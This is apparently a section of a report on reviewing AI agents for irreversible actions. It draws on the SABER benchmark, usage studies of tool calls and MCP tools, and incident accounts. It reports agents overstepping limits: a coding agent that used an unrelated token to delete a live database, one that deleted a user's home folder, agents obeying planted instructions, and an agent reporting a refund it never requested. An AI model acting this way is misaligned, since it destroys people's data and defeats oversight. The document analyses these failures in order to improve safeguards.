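There is a good argument for reviewing the model's judgement first. The same command to reset a database can be routine on a developer's laptop and disastrous on a live system. Likewise, using the shop's deletion function is dangerous if the customer only wanted a change of address. Hu and colleagues attribute 48% of the harmful runs in SABER to the agent misunderstanding its task, and 25% to planted instructions. A reviewer who examined only the tools would learn little about either cause.

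One of SABER's examples is less clear-cut. A user asks the agent to clear one project's old files from a shared machine, and the agent has two tools for the job. The first moves only that project's files into quarantine, while the second takes the project's name as input but deletes everyone's files. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the first and DeepSeek-R1 chose the second.

Hu and colleagues treat this as a test of judgement, which is fair because notes in the project explain both tools. But a code reviewer would probably object to a tool that asks for a project's name and then deletes every project. If a programmer fixed the tool, a model with poor judgement could no longer use it to delete other people's work.

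It is hard to say how many of SABER's harms better tools would prevent. Automatic rules recognised 70% of the harmful runs, so code could block many of these actions. But the researchers wrote many of the rules for particular traps, so a guard written in advance would catch fewer.

The two kinds of review find different problems:

| Problem | Testing the agent | Reading the tool's code |
|---|---|---|
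| The agent obeys instructions planted in a file | Finds it | Misses it, but can show how much damage is possible |
| The agent uses a correct tool at the wrong moment | Finds it if a test includes that situation | Usually misses it |
| The agent reports a refund it never requested | Finds it if the tester checks the records | Misses it |
| Someone has disabled a check | Finds it only if a test breaks the rule | Finds it |
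| A tool does more than its description says | Finds it only if the tester looks for that effect | Finds it |
| A tool runs without approval when nobody is available | Finds it only if a test removes the person | Finds it |
| The simulator leaves out a consequence | Misses it | Can find it in the real tool's code |

"Finds it" in the last column applies only if the reader is careful, and reviewers at Chromium OS approved many faulty access checks. The problem in the last row also occurs in practice. In the simulator behind CAREFUL-Bench, placing an order to buy shares doesn't reduce the account's balance, so a test of the final state would not show the money leaving.

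For an agent with a few narrow tools, it makes sense to read the tools' code first. There isn't much of it, the findings remain valid when the provider updates the model, and tests of the model are hard to interpret if the tools are broken. The shop has such an agent, so the reviewer could read its three effect paths, then run the change-of-address conversation 300 times against a copy of the database and count the missing accounts.

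The argument is much weaker for a coding agent with a tool that runs any command. Even if that tool's code is flawless, it can run a harmful command, because its job is to run whatever command the model sends. Unless the company restricts the tool, safety depends almost entirely on the model's judgement, and the reviewer should spend most of the time testing that.

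## Irreversible actions in deployed agents: usage data and incidents

Benchmarks such as SABER can't show how often agents do permanent damage in ordinary work. Two studies from 2026 cover ordinary use, one based on the calls agents make and the other on the tools people install. Neither records whether a call caused harm, so we have to rely on reports of individual incidents for evidence of harm.

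### Nearly a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that customers had built on the company's models. The calls date from late 2025 and early 2026. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading them, so they had Claude label each call, using the instructions and conversation that led up to it. These were the main results:

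- About 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible, or roughly 8,000 in the sample.
- 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- 73% appeared to involve a person in some way.

People were less involved in harder work. Claude found human involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests this is because approving every step becomes impractical when there are many, and because complex tasks may come more often from experienced users, who tend to give agents more independence.

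Data from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, fit the suggestion about experience. People who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving individual actions about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic takes the interruptions as a sign that experienced users still supervise their agents, and it argues against rules that would require a person to approve every action. Its argument makes sense for most actions. If an agent edits twenty files badly, the user can restore the old versions. But a user who interrupts an agent just after it has emailed a customer can't take the email back.

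If only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, a company could require approval for those alone, and its agents would pause about once every 125 calls. That doesn't seem like a heavy burden, but recognising the irreversible calls before they run is hard.

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, meaning how independently the agent seemed to be working. Anthropic then averaged the scores over groups of similar calls, including these:

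| Group of calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building backdoors that steal access keys, disguised as normal features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Showing patients' medical records to users who request them | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

The scores are meant only for comparing actions with one another, and they don't measure irreversibility. Nobody can unsend a meeting reminder, but that rarely matters. The low score for cryptocurrency trades is more surprising, because a bad trade can be expensive and permanent. An average can also obscure one huge trade among thousands of tiny ones.

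### What the 0.8% depends on

The study's main text gives one example of an irreversible action, sending an email to a customer. The exact definition is in an appendix. It matters most for disclosures, which would count as reversible if the definition covers only changes to data.

Labelling errors could also change the measured share a lot because the category is so small. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.4% of the reversible calls as irreversible, those mistakes would make up half of the calls labelled irreversible. If it missed half of the irreversible calls, the true share would be about twice the measured one. Anthropic checked the labels against its internal data where it could, but not against the customers' calls.

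The 73% figure for human involvement is an upper limit, because Claude sometimes found a person where there was none but was nearly always right when it found no one involved. The category is also broad. In the online shop, Claude might count the customer who asks for a refund as human involvement, though that customer provides little safeguard against an undeserved refund.

The 80% figure has a similar weakness because it describes agents, not individual calls. An agent that needs approval to issue refunds but not to delete accounts would count as having a safeguard, even when it deletes an account.

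Reviewers would most like to know how many irreversible calls had no safeguard, but they can't work that out from the three percentages. A fifth of all calls came from agents with no apparent safeguard, and these could include every irreversible call or none of them.

Anthropic judged each call separately because it has no reliable way to link a customer's requests into a session. This meant it couldn't detect harm that comes from a combination of calls, such as an address lookup followed by a reply to a stranger. The count also misses effects that aren't tool calls. For example, it would leave out the shop's most common irreversible effect, emailing a reply, because the shop's own code does that after the model has finished.

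Counting calls also gives more weight to agents that make many of them. If a coding agent reads and edits files 199 times on each task and then emails the result to a client, only 0.5% of its calls are irreversible, but every task includes an irreversible action. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the sample, so the share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be much higher than 0.8%.

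The sample mixes real work with tests. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades went through, and it believes many of the apparent data thefts were security evaluations. The true number of irreversible effects could therefore be lower. But the published groups leave out tasks that only a few customers perform, and these could include some of the most dangerous ones.

Anthropic has since published a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It covers only one coding product, so it can't show whether the 0.8% has changed for agents in general.

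### Tools that can change things

Stein's study of 177,436 public MCP tools seems at first to give a very different picture. Stein sorted the tools into three types: perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent. Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, they rose from 21% to 71%.

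Here too, a language model sorted the tools by type. Fourteen people with advanced degrees in machine learning each checked 100 tools and agreed with the model's choice 81% of the time. That agreement is high enough to support the finding of a change as large as the one Stein reported.

To estimate how much is at stake when an agent uses a tool, Stein relied on O\*NET, a US government database of occupations. The method has three steps:

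1. A language model matches the tool to one of nearly 19,000 work tasks in the database.
2. The database links that task to an occupation.
3. The tool gets the occupation's score, from 0 to 100, on a survey that asked workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer's reputation or finances. Stein counts scores below 50 as low stakes and scores above 75 as high.

Most action tools belonged to medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Finance was an exception, with more action tools than expected for a high-stakes field. The number of MCP servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

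This method is practical for sorting a huge number of tools, but it rates the stakes of the occupation rather than those of the action. Stein notes that medical tools tend to process images rather than authorise prescriptions, so a tool in a high-stakes occupation may do low-stakes work. The opposite error, rating a high-stakes action too low, matters more to a safety reviewer. For example, a tool that deletes a company's only database would probably count as systems administration, which is rated medium stakes.

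Downloads are also a weak guide to use. A download means that someone installed a package of tools, usually a developer setting up an agent on a new machine, but it doesn't show whether the agent ever called any of them. Stein treats each installation as one use of every tool in the package. If the shop published its order search and deletion tools together, they would have equal "usage", even if the agent searched for orders 10,000 times a month and deleted two accounts.

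Only about a fifth of the servers had download data, and the figures leave out remotely hosted tools. Stein warns that downloads may mostly reflect what developers are trying out, and checked this against usage counts from Smithery, a site that hosts MCP servers. Software and other IT tools made up 90% of downloads but 80% of uses on Smithery, so the download data lean somewhat towards developers.

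### Why most changes aren't permanent

The two studies are compatible because agents can change things often and still rarely do anything permanent. The action tools in Stein's study include ones that log in to a website, run code in an isolated test area or edit a file, and most of those effects are easy to undo. Programming is common in both studies, and programmers usually keep old versions of their files.

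Dividing 0.8% by 65% would not give the share of actions that are irreversible, because the 0.8% is a share of calls on Anthropic's models and the 65% is a share of downloads of public tools. Stein did not measure reversibility and suggests it as a topic for future work.

Whether an agent's actions are irreversible would be difficult to measure from a list of tools. A reviewer can grade a tool called "delete account" fairly easily, but a tool called "click" could save a draft or transfer someone's savings, depending on which button it clicks. General-purpose tools, such as ones that control a web browser, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads, and nearly all of those downloads were of tools that can act.

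Even the exact command doesn't settle whether an action can be undone, because the conversation Claude read when labelling the call may not mention whether there is a backup. The incidents below show how much can depend on such details.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

PocketOS is a small company whose software car-rental businesses use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives the founder's account of what happened:

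1. The agent was doing a routine task in "staging", a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a mismatch between login credentials.
2. It decided to fix the problem by deleting a volume, which is a unit of storage at Railway, the company's hosting provider.
3. To do that it needed an API token, a kind of password for programs. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
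4. It sent Railway a single request with the token and the volume's ID.
5. Railway deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database.

According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds. The next day, a Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began to rebuild the missing bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails.

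When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted an instruction not to run destructive commands in git, a system for storing versions of code, unless the user asked. Crane calls this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did, because a model writes such an explanation after the fact from the conversation in front of it. The incident shows that a written instruction did not stop the deletion request. Such an instruction would be near the bottom of the US military's ranking of remedies.

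Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* gives Railway's account of the incident. Customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions sent through the API took effect immediately. An earlier post by Abdelwahab includes a simplified version of the code behind the 48-hour window, which makes delayed deletion the default. Railway had therefore already built a suitable guard, but the agent's request went through the API, which bypassed it.

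Crane wrote that Railway gave customers no way to limit what a token could do, but Abdelwahab lists tokens limited to one workspace, one project or one environment. Abdelwahab also admits that Railway's process for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to pick. Both accounts could be partly right. A token for managing the live site's domains would need access to the live environment, so limiting it to that environment might not have protected the database there. The safest token for this job would allow only domain changes.

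Crane and Abdelwahab also describe the backups differently. Crane found that Railway stored a volume's backups in the volume itself, so deleting the volume deleted them too. Railway's documentation mentioned this. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. But Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case a data centre fails, and reports that the company eventually recovered everything.

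For at least 30 hours, the deletion was irreversible for PocketOS, which had no way to restore the data itself, but Railway could reverse it with some effort. Under Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, the deletion would probably get the extra grade for effects that only someone else can repair.

Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API, and it now delays deleting the backups too. If an agent sent the same request today, the customer could undo it, even with the same model, prompt and PocketOS code. A reviewer who read only the agent's side could not have known the request was irreversible, because that depended on how Railway handled it.

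### Deleted files and a lost television series

An incident from late 2025 involved a much simpler mistake. In *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a user describes asking Claude Code to clean up packages in an old project. It ran this command:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three items are folders in the project. The last, `~/`, is the user's entire home folder, and `rm -rf` deletes everything in the folders it is given without asking for confirmation. Docker's *Coding agent horror stories* lists documents, family photos and the saved passwords that other programs needed to log in among the losses. When the user wrote the post, they were still trying to find out whether any of it could be recovered.

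Claude made this diagnosis when it examined the log for the user afterwards, but the command would certainly have had this effect. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, so the user must have either approved the command or relaxed that setting. If they approved it, the case shows how easily a person can overlook two characters at the end of a line.

The evidence for a larger loss in September 2026 is much weaker. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reports a developer's claim that Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The claim comes from a Reddit post that is no longer online, so it would be unwise to draw conclusions about the cause. If the numbers are right, the agent deleted about 470 files a second, too fast for anyone watching the screen to stop it. A limit on how many files an agent may delete without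 approval could have stopped it almost at once.

It is unclear whether an AI agent was involved in the loss of a Swedish television series in October 2026. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* ("TV4 postpones premiere"), relayed a newspaper's claim, based on unnamed sources, that a production company had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted a finished season of *The Challenge*, the result of many hundreds of days of work. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it knew nothing about any AI involvement.

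A day later, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* repeated the claim in its headline, though the article noted that TV4 blamed "the human factor". Priestley (2026) then reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4's investigation had found human error and no AI involvement. The backup had also failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could cut the season again, but the premiere moved to 2027.

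A named executive's account of an investigation is better evidence than an anonymous claim, but TV4 has a reason to protect its own reputation and its partner's, and these reports don't include the investigation itself. The case is useful here mainly for comparison, because it shows that a failed backup can turn an ordinary human mistake into months of extra work.

The next table covers the three cases with enough detail to compare:

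| Incident | Effect point | What made it reachable | Missing guard | Backups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Railway's function for deleting a volume | A token with access to the whole account, in an unrelated file | The 48-hour delay that Railway's website already had | Lost with the volume, except for Railway's offsite copies and a three-month-old backup |
| Home folder | The `rm` command | The user's own permissions on the computer | A limit on deletions outside the project | The user didn't know whether recovery was possible |
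| Television series | Deletion of the edited season from a server | Access to the production server | Unclear | Failed, but the raw footage survived |

### What a review would have caught

A review of effect points at Railway could well have prevented the PocketOS incident. A reviewer would search for the code that deletes a volume, list everything that calls it, and easily see that only some routes go through the 48-hour delay. This is the same kind of gap as the overnight script that could skip the shop's refund checks.

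At PocketOS, the same review would have found much less. The company's code contained no instruction to delete the volume, because the agent wrote the request itself and sent it with a general tool for running commands, and that tool's code had no flaw. A reviewer might have concluded that the agent could send any request, but that is true of most coding agents and doesn't show what damage this one could do.

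A permissions review would have been more useful there. The reviewer would have listed every token and password in files the agent could read, including the domain token, and found out what each one allowed. The domain token's name and purpose would have looked harmless, so the reviewer would have needed to check with Railway what it could actually do.

If PocketOS had run a recovery drill by creating a test volume, backing it up and deleting it through the API, it would have learned that the deletion was immediate and removed the backup too. The information about backups was also in Railway's documentation, but a reviewer would have had to notice the right sentence.

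The home folder is a harder case for a review of effect points. A reviewer would notice that the agent can run `rm`, and might add a check that blocks deletions outside the project. But a command can delete files in many ways, including through a script that the agent has just written, and a check of the command's text will miss some of them. Running the agent under an account, or in a container, that has no access to the rest of the computer is more reliable. Docker has a commercial interest in recommending containers, but the argument is sound. A reviewer can't confirm this protection by reading the agent's code, because it depends on configuration.

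Configuration can also determine whether an agent's actions affect real systems. In disclosures that began in July 2026, Anthropic reported that its models had broken into other organisations' live systems during cybersecurity tests that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) covers some of these disclosures.

For the television series, if TV4 is right, no review of an agent would have helped. Testing the backup would have.

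All the incidents in the table are deletions, so a working backup would have greatly reduced the harm in each one. But these cases don't justify putting recovery first in every review, because backups can't undo a disclosure. For disclosures, a company has to rely on checks before an action takes effect and on limiting what the agent can read.

The best remedy is debatable even for deletions. Crane wants providers to require a confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as a code sent by text message. Railway chose a delay instead. A confirmation can prevent the deletion altogether, but people may approve requests without reading them, as the owner of the home folder may have done. A delay doesn't require anyone to be paying attention when the request is made, but someone has to notice the mistake before the delay ends. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour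 delay would have been more than enough.

A delay would work less well for the shop. If the agent wrongly deletes the account of a customer who orders once a year, nobody may notice for months. The right length for the delay depends on how quickly somebody would discover the error, which a reviewer could estimate from past complaints.

### Why these incidents don't give a rate

Publicly reported incidents are a poor sample of what goes wrong. A missing database is obvious within minutes, and its owner has good reason to complain in public. A customer who gets 40 cents instead of $40 may only write to the shop. If an agent reveals someone's address, the company may not find out, or may keep quiet if it does. The table includes no incidents involving payments or disclosures, but this doesn't show that they are rare. Stein mentions agents that exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records,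 and others that criminals manipulated into transferring cryptocurrency.

The reports can also exaggerate the number of incidents. A list compiled from the headlines of 15 October 2026 would have included the television series. The people who write about incidents often have something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers, Railway wanted to keep its customers, and Docker sells a remedy.

The main limitation is that nobody has published how many times agents deleted a volume or a folder correctly, so we can't calculate how often they do it wrongly. Anthropic's study counts irreversible calls but doesn't record which of them were mistakes.

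Irreversible mistakes can be frequent even if only a small share of calls are irreversible. Suppose a company's agents make a million calls a month, and 0.8% of them, or 8,000, are irreversible. If one in 2,000 of those is a serious mistake, the company will have four serious incidents a month. The one-in-2,000 figure is invented, and no study provides a real one.

Railway may now be able to produce a better estimate for deletions. Customers can undo them for 48 hours, so the company could calculate the share that are undone. That share would miss mistakes that nobody notices in time, and it would include deletions undone because customers changed their minds. Railway would also need a way to tell agents from other programs, because the request that deleted PocketOS's database looked just like one from an ordinary script.
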